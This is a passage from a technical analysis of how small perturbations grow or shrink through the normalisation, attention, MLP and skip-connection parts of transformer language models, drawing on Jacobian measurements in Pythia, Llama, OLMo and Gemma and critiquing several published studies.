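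Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector $x$ by its root-mean-square value $S=\|x\|/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the width, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_j$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the length $\|x\|$ by $x^{\top}\delta/\|x\|$. By the quotient rule, the normalised vector, before the gains, changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{S} - \frac{x\,(x^{\top}\delta)}{S\,\|x\|^2} = \frac1S\,P_\perp\,\delta, \qquad P_\perp = I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

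As in the model's final normalisation, $P_\perp$ removes the radial component of $\delta$, the part that points along the stream. Without the gains, the Jacobian of RMSNorm therefore has one singular value of zero and $D-1$ singular values of $1/S$. The gains scale each coordinate $j$ by $\gamma_j$, so the largest singular value is at most $\max_j|\gamma_j|/S$. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates but otherwise works the same way.

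Normalisation can shrink a perturbation where the stream is long and amplify it where the stream is short. Jaca and colleagues describe only the first case, in which normalisation counteracts the stretching in attention and the MLP. With $S=5$ and gains of one, the perturbation that reaches attention is a fifth as long as the one in the stream, but with $S=0.1$ it is ten times as long. Amplification is most likely in the first blocks, before the updates have accumulated.

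A few very large coordinates can dominate $S$. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) cites earlier work that found single activations more than 3,000 times the average size. In a vector of width 4,096 whose other coordinates have size one, a single coordinate of 3,000 raises $S$ from 1 to about 47. Normalisation then shrinks perturbations to that token's other coordinates by a factor of about 47 before they reach attention and the MLP.

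### Attention: changed weights and changed values

Let $u_j$ be the normalised vector of token $j$, $a_{ij}$ the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, and $V$ the product of the value and output matrices. One attention head gives token $i$ the update $\sum_j a_{ij}Vu_j$. If the inputs change, the product rule splits the response into two sums:

$$\underbrace{\sum_j \delta a_{ij}\,V u_j}_{\text{changed weights, old values}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\,V\,\delta u_j}_{\text{old weights, changed values}} .$$

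With the old attention weights, the response is a weighted average of the changes in the values. At any token, its length is at most the largest perturbation at any token times the largest singular value of $V$. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the attention weights can only mix perturbations in this average, not stretch them. But they measured the largest singular value of $V$ as above one at every layer, so $V$ can still amplify perturbations.

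The limit also applies to each token separately. The combined change over all tokens can be much larger, because many tokens may attend to the perturbed one.

The changed weights depend on the scores $z_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wu_j$, where $W$ contains the query and key matrices and the usual scaling. A perturbation changes them by $\delta z_{ij} = \delta u_i^{\top}Wu_j + u_i^{\top}W\delta u_j$. Softmax converts this into the weight changes $\delta a_i = J_{\mathrm{sm}}\,\delta z_i$, with

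$$J_{\mathrm{sm}} = \mathrm{diag}(a_i) - a_i a_i^{\top}.$$

Its largest singular value is at most ½, whatever the scores. The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so this singular value is the maximum of $v^{\top}J_{\mathrm{sm}}v$ over all vectors $v$ of length one. Written out,

$$v^{\top}J_{\mathrm{sm}}v = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the numbers $v_j$ under the attention weights. A variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range, and two coordinates of a vector of length one differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most $\tfrac14\cdot2=\tfrac12$. It reaches ½ when two tokens share all the weight equally.

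This bound doesn't limit the response as a whole, because the weight changes multiply the values. Substituting them into the first sum gives

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(\delta z_{ij}-\overline{\delta z_i}\big)\,Vu_j, \qquad \overline{\delta z_i}=\sum_k a_{ik}\,\delta z_{ik},$$

the covariance between the score changes and the values. Suppose two tokens have weights of ½ and values of 10 and −10. Raising the first score by 0.1 moves 0.025 of the weight from the second token to the first, and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. Longer inputs increase both the score changes and the differences between the values, so this response grows with the square of the inputs' length. No fixed bound holds for inputs of every length, but normalisation keeps the length limited.

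The covariance vanishes if a token puts all its attention weight on one other token. To check this, Jaca and colleagues divided the entropy of the attention weights by its largest possible value and found ratios between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers. For a token that can attend to 1,000 tokens, that is the same entropy as an even spread over 16 to 250 of them, so the weights remain sensitive to the scores.

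The changed weights may still contribute less than the changed values. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida multiplied the attention Jacobian of a model trained on Sudoku by the model's current state and got a vector that points in almost the same direction as the attention output. The changed-values sum alone gives exactly that output, so they infer that the changed weights contribute little. However, this test covers only the direction that lengthens every token vector by the same percentage. A perturbation that moves tokens relative to each other could shift the weights much more.

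### The gated MLP

The MLP in many current models has two input matrices instead of one. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}u)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}u\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. Each hidden unit therefore multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, and the product rule gives

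$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\mathrm{up}} + \mathrm{diag}(d)\,W_{\mathrm{gate}}\big],$$

$$s=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}u), \qquad d=(W_{\mathrm{up}}u)\odot\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_{\mathrm{gate}}u).$$

The tanh and ReLU units of the random networks above have a slope of at most one, but a gated unit becomes more sensitive as its activations grow, because it multiplies a function of its gate input by a second number. If the gate input is 3 and the second number is 2, raising the gate input by 0.1 changes the product by about 0.22, and raising the second number by 0.1 changes it by about 0.29. If they are 6 and 4, the changes are about 0.40 and 0.60.

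Jaca and colleagues derive an estimate of the MLP's mean squared stretching, $\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\|_F^2/D$. The Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per hidden unit, and its squared norm contains a term for each unit and cross terms between units. They drop the cross terms, which have varying signs and should mostly cancel, and assume that every unit's weight vectors have the average length. With $D_{\mathrm{ff}}$ hidden units, this leaves

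$$\frac{\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\|_F^2}{D} \approx \frac{\|W_{\mathrm{down}}\|_F^2}{D\,D_{\mathrm{ff}}}\Big[\|W_{\mathrm{gate}}\|_F^2\;\overline{d^2} + \|W_{\mathrm{up}}\|_F^2\;\overline{s^2}\Big],$$

where the bars denote averages over the hidden units. The formula needs only the sizes of three weight matrices and the activations of one forward pass. In the trained model, it followed the exact value closely across the layers. It was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the measured mean.

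The MLP stretches random perturbations about as much as random matrices of the same size would at the same activations. This is weak evidence about growth in any particular direction.

### The skip connection

Let $M = \frac1S J_F\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P_\perp$ be the Jacobian of the update with respect to the stream, where $J_F$ belongs to attention or the MLP. (For attention, each token has its own normalisation.) The whole sublayer then has the Jacobian $I+M$. Its eigenvalues are those of $M$ plus one, because $Mv=\mu v$ implies $(I+M)v=(1+\mu)v$. Singular values don't follow this rule, as four examples in two dimensions show:

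| $M$ | Singular values of $M$ | Singular values of $I+M$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 I$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| $-\tfrac12 I$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Quarter turn, halved | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.12, 1.12 |
| Rows $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ | 1, 0 | 1.62, 0.62 |

Three of these updates have the same singular values, but one of the resulting sublayers lengthens every perturbation by half, another shortens every perturbation by half, and the third hardly changes their length. The singular values of $M$ only bound those of $I+M$, which lie between $1-\sigma_{\max}(M)$ and $1+\sigma_{\max}(M)$. In the last example, $I+M$ stretches one direction by 62 per cent even though both its eigenvalues are one.

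For a perturbation in a random direction, the mean squared stretching of $I+M$ is

$$1 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,M}{D} + \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{D},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,M$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. With random weights the trace averages to zero, so the result is above one. A trained sublayer can have a negative trace and shorten typical perturbations, even if $J_F$ is large.

The skip connection also preserves the radial component that normalisation removes. This component does not change the next sublayer's output, but that sublayer's update turns the stream, so the perturbation is no longer entirely radial. For example, an update at right angles to the stream and half as long turns the stream by 27 degrees. About 45 per cent of the perturbation's length then lies at right angles to the new stream, and this component changes the output of the following sublayer.

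### Measurements in trained models

Jaca and colleagues measured the parts of a block in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model of width 1,536 that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1 model. They computed the MLP Jacobians exactly and estimated the largest singular value of attention by power iteration. They repeated the measurements on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and reported qualitatively identical results.

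| Quantity | Result across the layers |
|---|---|
| Attention: largest singular value | Above one at every layer; grows roughly as the square root of the context length |
| Query–key and value–output matrices: largest singular values | Above one at every layer |
| MLP: largest singular value | Above one at every layer; rises towards the last layers |
| MLP: mean squared stretching | Above one except in the first few layers; rises towards the last layers |

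These values describe attention and the MLP after normalisation, so a value above one doesn't imply that the block amplifies a perturbation in the stream. If an MLP has a mean squared stretching of 4 and the stream has $S=10$, then with gains of one the squared response is 0.04 times the squared perturbation, so the response is about a fifth as long as the perturbation.

The growth with context length has at least two possible explanations. Jaca and colleagues attribute it to the products of token vectors in the scores. But one token's perturbation can also spread to many later tokens, which gives the same square-root growth even with fixed attention weights. Tomihari and Karakida quote an upper bound on the attention Jacobian that also rises as the square root of the number of tokens, and part of that bound remains even if the scores don't change. Measuring the two effects separately would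 show which is responsible.

In another experiment, Jaca and colleagues limited attention to the most recent $w$ tokens and counted how many tokens the model generated before a perturbed and an unperturbed run chose different ones. With $w=1$, the runs never diverged, because no token could affect another. Very small windows led to almost immediate divergence, medium windows to none, and large windows to late divergence. With medium windows, the runs chose the same tokens until those tokens filled the window and the perturbed prompt was no longer in it. This confirms that attention carries perturbations to later tokens, but the token count doesn't measure growth from layer to layer.

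In one experiment, small perturbations to a single token's embedding passed through all layers, with every part of the block acting together. They grew rapidly in the first few layers, kept roughly the same length through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The perturbations were in the linear range, so their size does not explain this pattern.

The overall pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would predict from the MLP measurements alone. The perturbation grows fastest in the first few layers, where the MLP's mean squared stretching is below one, and shrinks in the last layers, where the MLP stretches the most.

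The early growth could occur because the residual stream is still small in the first layers. In the random-weight theory, a block multiplies the squared perturbation by $1+a/q$, where $q=S^2$. With $a=0.05$ and $q=0.01$, the first block multiplies it by 6. If that block's update raises $q$ to 0.11, the next multiplies it by only 1.45. So random weights can produce rapid growth that soon levels off, without any special effect of training.

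The late decline requires training, because with random weights a typical perturbation never gets shorter. So in the last layers, the perturbation must change the trained updates in a direction partly opposite to its own. Jaca and colleagues interpret the plateau as the stage where the model mixes contextual information, and the decline as the stage where it settles on the next token. The measurements fit this interpretation but don't test it. Comparing the direction of the change in each sublayer's update with that of the perturbation would at least show which sublayers cause the decline.

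The profile shows the perturbation's absolute length. If the residual stream's norm keeps growing through the plateau, as it does in most pre-normalised models, the perturbation is already shrinking relative to the stream there.

### Normalisation after the addition

The network in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, which applies one attention layer repeatedly, has no MLP, causal mask or position information. Each pass computes

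$$X \;\to\; \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(X+\eta\,(C+\mathrm{Attn}(X))\big),$$

where $C$ is the original input, which the network adds again at every pass, and $\eta$ is a step size. RMSNorm here scales each token to length one before it applies the gains. If every token has a length of at least $R$ before normalisation, the Jacobian $J$ of one pass satisfies

$$\sigma_{\max}(J) \le \frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{R}\,\big(1+\eta\,\sigma_{\max}(J_{\mathrm{Attn}})\big).$$

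Increasing $\eta$ strengthens attention's response but usually also lengthens the token vectors. Tomihari and Karakida show that the largest singular value stays bounded however large $\eta$ becomes, as long as the updates don't vanish.

A rotation shows why the exponent can be zero. Suppose each update is at right angles to the current vector and $\eta\omega$ times as long. Every vector and every perturbation then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\omega^2}$ per pass, and dividing by the length of the vector cancels this growth exactly. Normalisation removes the growth that a perturbation shares with the state, leaving only the excess.

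In experiments on Sudoku puzzles, the normalised networks had exponents clustered around zero, and the most accurate ones had a largest exponent of about 0.1 per pass through the layer. Networks with weights constrained to make them converge had negative exponents and lower accuracy. Tomihari and Karakida conclude that exponents near zero indicate good performance. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained the normalised networks for 100 epochs but the unnormalised and constrained networks for only one, as longer training was unstable. They also computed the exponents on a single puzzle, over 16 passes through the layer.

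On language modelling, the exponent of $0.196\pm0.016$ per pass (rounded to 0.20 earlier) corresponds to about 23-fold growth over 16 passes. The network had 96.2 million parameters and was trained on BabyLM, a corpus of about 10 million words. It was a very weak language model, with a validation loss of 5.67, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 290 tokens. A GPT-2 model trained on the same text had a similar validation loss of 5.58, but it had mostly memorised the corpus, with a training loss of 1.49.

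How much of this applies to an ordinary stack of different blocks? The Jacobian of normalisation is the same, but its position matters. In a pre-normalised block, the skip connection bypasses normalisation, and the corresponding bound is

$$\sigma_{\max}(I+M) \le 1+\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{S}\,\sigma_{\max}(J_F).$$

As the norm of the residual stream grows, this bound approaches one, not zero. Normalisation before a sublayer therefore weakens the sublayer's response but doesn't shrink the perturbation already in the stream. The repeated layer's exponents are easier to compare with relative exponents, since both discount the growth of the state. Even this comparison is limited, because a repeated layer can stretch the same directions at every pass, while different blocks stretch different directions unless training aligns them.

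### How the lengthening stream weakens later blocks

In 2023, interpretability researchers noticed that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over long runs of layers in many trained models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or almost fivefold in total. If each layer had added an update of constant size at right angles to the stream, the norm would have grown by at most a factor of 2.9 over the same layers.

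*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why updates might grow. If $L$ earlier layers have each added an independent vector of length one, the stream is about $\sqrt L$ long, so a new layer needs an update of about that length to overwrite it. Larger updates lengthen the stream further, so the next layer needs an even larger one. If every update is at right angles to the stream and 30 per cent as long, the stream grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+0.3^2} \approx 1.044$, or 4.4 per cent, per layer, which is close to the rate in GPT-2 XL.

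The skip connection carries a perturbation forward unchanged, so this growth alone reduces the perturbation's relative size. If the later blocks didn't respond to a perturbation in GPT-2 XL, it would have an absolute exponent of zero and a relative exponent of −0.044 per layer. Its relative size would fall to 27 per cent of its initial value over 30 layers.

How much the later blocks respond depends on whether their weights and gains grow with the stream. Suppose the first block adds 10 per cent to the squared length of a perturbation and the stream lengthens by 4.5 per cent per block. If $J_F$ and the gains keep their size, the responses decline exponentially and the perturbation's length grows by at most a factor of 1.8, however many blocks follow. If $J_F$ and the gains grow as fast as the stream, every block adds the same 10 per cent to the squared length, and the perturbation is 4.6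 times as long after 32 blocks.

Trained models seem to be somewhere in between. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 language models from nine families and found that the normalisation gains increase with depth, especially those before the MLP. This partly compensates for the longer stream. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B the updates lengthen more slowly than the stream. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern during training in smaller models. The variance of the stream grew substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and MLP outputs grew only moderately, though the MLP's grew faster than attention's.

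*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a defect because the Jacobians of deep blocks approach the identity, so these blocks contribute little. It proposes LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt\ell$ to limit the growth of the residual stream.

With random weights, LayerNorm Scaling doesn't make later blocks respond more. With $q_0=c=1$ in the earlier theory and an MLP whose output is proportional to its input, the stream at block 32 is much shorter than it would be without scaling. The shorter stream increases the response, but the extra division reduces it by more, so the squared response is only about a fifth of its unscaled value. If deeper layers contribute more after training with LayerNorm Scaling, the learned weights must be the cause.

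*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) partially tests LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. It found that models that start with few layers and gain more during training used their depth more than ordinary models. This advantage remained when both kinds of model had LayerNorm Scaling, at 360 million and at 1.7 billion parameters, so the scaling alone had not removed the underuse of depth.

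Srivastava and Kanan dispute that a growing stream is a defect. Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces each layer's separate gains with shared ones that follow a learned schedule over depth, and also applies gains to each sublayer's output. The trained schedule reduced sublayer inputs and amplified sublayer outputs, so at 1.3 billion parameters the stream had 4 to 100 times as much variance as in the standard model. LayerRoPE still reached a lower loss than the alternatives at every size tested. In a separate test with narrow networks, it kept improving up to 512 layers, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

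Very deep networks can therefore be trained with a long stream. Perturbations don't necessarily grow less in these networks, because smaller inputs and a larger $S$ weaken a sublayer's response while larger output gains strengthen it. We can't tell from the losses which effect is stronger.

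## Stretching over the full depth of trained language models

A block can stretch some perturbation strongly and still add little to the growth over the whole stack, because later blocks may not respond to the direction it stretches. Suppose each block takes the component of the stream along a unit vector $v$ and adds it back along a unit vector $u$, so that its Jacobian is $I+uv^{\top}$. The growth over 32 blocks then depends almost entirely on how the vectors are arranged:

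| Arrangement | Most that one block can stretch | Most that 32 blocks can stretch |
|---|---|---|
| $u=v$, the same in every block | 2 | 4.3 billion |
| $u$ at right angles to $v$, both the same in every block | 1.62 | 32 |
| $u$ at right angles to $v$, with a new pair in every block at right angles to all the others | 1.62 | 1.62 |

In the first arrangement, each block amplifies what the previous one wrote, so the growth factors multiply. In the second, all blocks read the same component and write to the same direction, but none reads another's output. Their contributions add up to $I+32\,uv^{\top}$, and growth is proportional to depth. In the third, each contribution ends up in a different direction, and the total is no larger than a single block's.

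### Pythia during training

Farid measured both kinds of stretching over the course of training in two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. The Pythia developers published copies of the weights from many training steps, and Farid used eleven of these checkpoints for Pythia-70M and six for Pythia-160M, ranging from random weights to the final step. The inputs were eight short sentence openings, each cut or repeated to 16 tokens. For each block and for the whole stack, Farid estimated the largest singular value over all 16 tokens together.

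| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single blocks, relative | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack per layer, absolute | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence ratio $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Growth over the whole stack (calculated) | 190 | 800–1,200 | 220 | 1,050 |
| Exponent of the whole stack per layer, relative (calculated) | 0.3 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

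Training made the individual blocks much more sensitive, and their exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint. The exponent of the whole stack barely rose. In Pythia-70M, it stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 of 143,000 onwards. The whole stack of the trained Pythia-160M can stretch a perturbation by a factor of at most about a thousand, whereas the factor would be about $5\times10^{13}$ if every block stretched the same perturbation as much as it could.

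The first two rows can't be compared directly, because one is relative to the stream's length and the other is absolute, so the calculated rows correct for this. Dividing the whole-stack exponent by $\kappa$ gives the mean absolute exponent of a single block. Subtracting the relative exponent leaves the growth rate of the stream, which is about 0.5 per layer for the untrained Pythia-70M and 0.8 to 1.0 for the trained one. Removing this growth from the whole-stack exponent gives the maximum growth of a perturbation relative to the stream, which is a factor of 2 to 10 from the first layer to the last. This range holds for both models before and after training, and training doesn't clearly increase the growth.

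Farid reads the fall in $\kappa$ as a loss of alignment between the directions that consecutive layers expand. But $\kappa$ could also fall if the blocks were just as unrelated before training, and training gave each one a few very large singular values. $\ln\sigma_{\max}$ would then rise for every block, while a perturbation arriving from an unrelated block would lie mostly outside the few directions with large singular values. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the directions themselves.

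The exponents also varied across layers and training steps. With random weights, the relative exponent was about 1.2 in the first block of both models and fell with depth, to 0.53 in the last block of the smaller model and 0.39 in the last block of the larger one. The early blocks stretch more because the residual stream still has a small norm there. By step 128, the exponent of the last block in Pythia-70M had dropped to 0.22, and all the blocks later became more expansive. Both models are very small and were tested on only a few short inputs, so these numbers may not hold for current models.

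### Do consecutive blocks stretch the same directions?

Fernando and Guitchounts made that comparison in much larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the residual stream at each passage's last token and gave it to the block as a one-token context.

Running the last token on its own leaves out the paths through other tokens and also changes what the block computes at that token. The token puts an attention weight of one on itself instead of dividing its attention among all the tokens of the passage, which exaggerates how strongly attention responds to a change at that token. Because the attention output is different, the MLP also receives a different input from the one in the real run. The matrices are therefore exact derivatives at a realistic vector, but for a block that sees only one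 token.

The overlap score for consecutive blocks compares the 64 most stretched directions on each side. Random directions score 0.016 in Llama and OLMo, and 0.025 in Gemma, whose width is only 2,560.

| | Mean overlap | Multiple of random | Overlap at the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 1.05 | 0.068 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.016 | 1.00 | |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.032 | 2.0 | 0.106 |
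| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.016 | 0.64 | 0.050 |

Even scores this close to 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, can still allow exponential growth. One direction that passes perfectly from block to block is enough to produce it, and that direction adds only 1/64, or 0.016, to the score. Trained OLMo exceeds the random score by exactly that much. Llama's mean score is too low to include such a direction, so its blocks do seem to be unrelated in this sense.

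Fernando and Guitchounts found a clearer effect in OLMo after subtracting the identity that comes from the skip connection. The mean overlap rose to 0.060, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Llama had no such peak. Training therefore increased the alignment between consecutive blocks in OLMo from a random starting point. Nobody has measured the overlap in Pythia, but if Pythia behaved the same way, its falling $\kappa$ would have to come from the more uneven stretching within each block.

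Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, seem to report the opposite. Across more than 30 language models, they found that training aligns the leading singular directions of different blocks, especially neighbouring ones. They use the Jacobian of the update alone, without the skip connection, and take it from the full context. To compare a block's Jacobian $J$ with another block, they compute

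$$A = U_K'^{\top} J\, V_K',$$

where the columns of $V_K'$ and $U_K'$ are the other block's $K$ leading input and output directions. If both blocks have the same leading directions, $A$ is diagonal and contains the $K$ largest singular values of $J$. On the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", these matrices were close to diagonal in trained models for blocks 9 to 16. In untrained models they were not, except when a block was compared with itself.

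This measure compares inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, but exponential growth requires one block's outputs to match the next block's inputs. The second arrangement at the start of the section has perfect coupling by the measure of Aubry and colleagues, since $u$ and $v$ are the same in every block, but no overlap between outputs and inputs, since $u$ is at right angles to $v$. The two findings can therefore both be true. Trained blocks may respond to similar features of the stream and write similar updates without amplifying each other's updates. Growth should then be closer to proportional than to exponential.

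Aubry and colleagues also summarise the coupling in a single score,

$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\|A - S_K\|_F}{\sum_{i\le K} s_i},$$

in which $S_K$ is the diagonal matrix of the $K$ largest singular values $s_i$ of $J$. It rose during training in Pythia 6.9B and 12B. Across models, it correlated with benchmark performance with an $R^2$ of 0.80, a closer relationship than for parameter count, depth or width. The score has a flaw, however. If two blocks are entirely unrelated, $A$ is close to zero, and $K$ equal singular values then give $c_K = 1-1/\sqrt K$. In the comparison across models, $K$ was a tenth of the width, so this is about 0.95 for a width of 4,096. The score can therefore increase because a model is wider or because its blocks stretch more evenly, and part of the correlation may have nothing to do with coupling. The diagonal matrices are the stronger evidence.

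### Three ranges of depth

Fernando and Guitchounts found that the Jacobians of early and late layers have much higher condition numbers (the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value) than those of middle layers. In Llama, the condition number is around a million in layers 0 to 4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. OLMo and Gemma have a similar pattern.

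In the late layers, the high condition number comes from a collapse in the smallest singular value, not from strong growth. The largest singular value is fairly stable from the middle of the network to the end, while perturbations along a few directions shrink almost to nothing in each late block. In Llama's middle layers, only 17 to 30 per cent of the mean Jacobian's eigenvalues exceed one in magnitude. Because the blocks are non-normal, this doesn't imply that most perturbations shrink there.

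Non-normality declines with depth. In Llama, the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47. Fernando and Guitchounts also measure self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions that a block stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. Self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix.

| Self-alignment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
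| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In untrained OLMo, the Jacobians of all but the first few blocks are nearly symmetric, as the theory of random weights would suggest. They are close to the identity because the residual stream has a large norm compared with the updates. Training makes the Jacobians of the early and middle blocks much less symmetric and changes those of the late blocks only a little.

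Late blocks look symmetric because the skip connection makes up most of their Jacobian. Once the identity, which is the skip connection's contribution, is subtracted, the self-alignment of the remainder stays below about 0.20 at every depth in Llama. The remainder's Frobenius norm falls with depth from 96 per cent of the whole Jacobian's norm to 52 per cent. If the remainder is roughly orthogonal to the identity, its norm falls from 3.6 times the identity's norm to 0.6 times, although a negative trace could change this estimate considerably. The decline fits the rapid early growth that Jaca and colleagues saw in a different model.

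Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early blocks as near-pure rotators, partly because about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues in every block come in complex pairs. But a rotation preserves all lengths and has a condition number of one, while these blocks have condition numbers of about a million. The share of complex eigenvalues isn't a sign of learned structure, because a random matrix has a similar share. By a standard result of random matrix theory, a matrix of width $d$ with independent Gaussian entries has only about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ real eigenvalues. For a width of 4,096 that is 51, so 98.8 per cent of the eigenvalues are complex.

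### A few directions dominate the product

In Llama, the effective rank of the cumulative Jacobian falls from about 436 for the last block alone to 6.7 for all 32 blocks. In Gemma, it falls to 5.9 over 42 blocks. In OLMo, the cumulative Jacobian over all blocks has an effective rank of about 326 at initialisation and about 42 after training, so most of the concentration comes from training.

The starting values of 436 and 326 would probably be even higher in a full calculation, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values when they multiplied the matrices, so the effective rank couldn't exceed 512. This cap hardly affects the small values. In OLMo, the measured effective rank of the product of all 32 blocks fell by a factor of eight during training. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the decrease as two orders of magnitude, but they compare the product of all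 32 blocks after training with a single block before training, which had an effective rank of about 4,006.

A low effective rank means only that a few perturbations grow far more than the rest, so it doesn't support their conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end.

The effective rank also depends on which matrices were multiplied. For the experiment described next, Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 passages and multiplied the averages. They don't specify this for the main result, but they probably did the same there, because the values are so similar (6.7 and 7.1 for Llama, 5.9 both times for Gemma). Averaging can raise or lower the effective rank. If half the passages have the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and half have $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, one direction dominates in every passage, but the mean stretches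 both equally. If the two Jacobians are instead $\mathrm{diag}(2,2)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,-2)$, every passage stretches both directions equally, but the mean is $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, which keeps only the first.

What causes the concentration? Fernando and Guitchounts use the Schur decomposition, which writes any square matrix as

$$J = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^{*}.$$

Here $Q$ is unitary, the complex counterpart of a rotation, $\Lambda$ is diagonal with the eigenvalues as its entries, and $N$ has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. A matrix is normal exactly when $N=0$. They multiplied $N$ by a factor $c$ in every block, which leaves the block's eigenvalues unchanged, and recomputed the product. The non-normal matrix from the earlier sections, with rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, already has the form $\Lambda + N$, so $c$ multiplies only the 10. At $c=1$ one singular value is about 400 times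 the other and the effective rank is close to 1. At $c=0$ both singular values are 0.5 and the effective rank is 2.

| Effective rank of the full product | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ (normal blocks) | 45 | 314 | 39 |
| $c=1$ (trained blocks) | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| $c=2$ | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained blocks, each in a random orientation | 16.5 | 305 | |
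| $N$ replaced by Gaussian numbers of the same total size | 216 | 349 | |

The paper doesn't explain why the value for trained OLMo is 55.5 here but 42 for the main product. Removing $N$ raises the effective rank about sixfold in all three models but has little effect in untrained OLMo. As $c$ increases from zero, the norm of the product also rises by several orders of magnitude. Applying the same procedure to the Jacobians without the identity gives nearly the same ratios, so the skip connection isn't responsible.

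The experiment rules out the eigenvalues as the cause. It doesn't separate non-normality from uneven stretching, because a normal matrix's singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. At fixed eigenvalues, $N$ is the only thing that can make the stretching more uneven. The Gaussian replacement has the same size as $N$ but spreads the stretching over thousands of directions, and the effective rank rises. (It also changes the eigenvalues, contrary to the description in the paper, since a full random matrix isn't triangular.)

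The random orientations are the more informative control. Fernando and Guitchounts replaced $Q$ in each block with an independent random unitary matrix, which preserves the block's singular values and skip connection and destroys only its relation to the other blocks. In Llama, the effective rank is still only 16.5, so most of the concentration doesn't depend on coordination between blocks. In OLMo, it rises from 55.5 to 305, almost as high as with normal blocks, so coordination is essential there. This agrees with the overlaps between consecutive blocks, which were at the random level in Llama and twice that in OLMo.

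Random matrix theory explains how unrelated blocks can do this. The participation ratio, $P=(\sum_i s_i^2)^2/\sum_i s_i^4$, is another count of the dominant directions. For wide blocks in random orientations, the participation ratio of the product satisfies

$$\frac{d}{P} - 1 = \sum_{\ell}\Big(\frac{d}{P_\ell}-1\Big).$$

Fernando and Guitchounts report participation ratios of 9 to 1,860 for single blocks. At width 4,096, the product of 32 unrelated blocks, each with a participation ratio of 1,860, would have a participation ratio of about 104. Replacing one of them with a block whose ratio is 9 would reduce this to about 8. A single very uneven block early in the network can therefore account for most of the bottleneck, and the measured effective rank does fall most steeply at the early layers.

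### Which layers are most sensitive?

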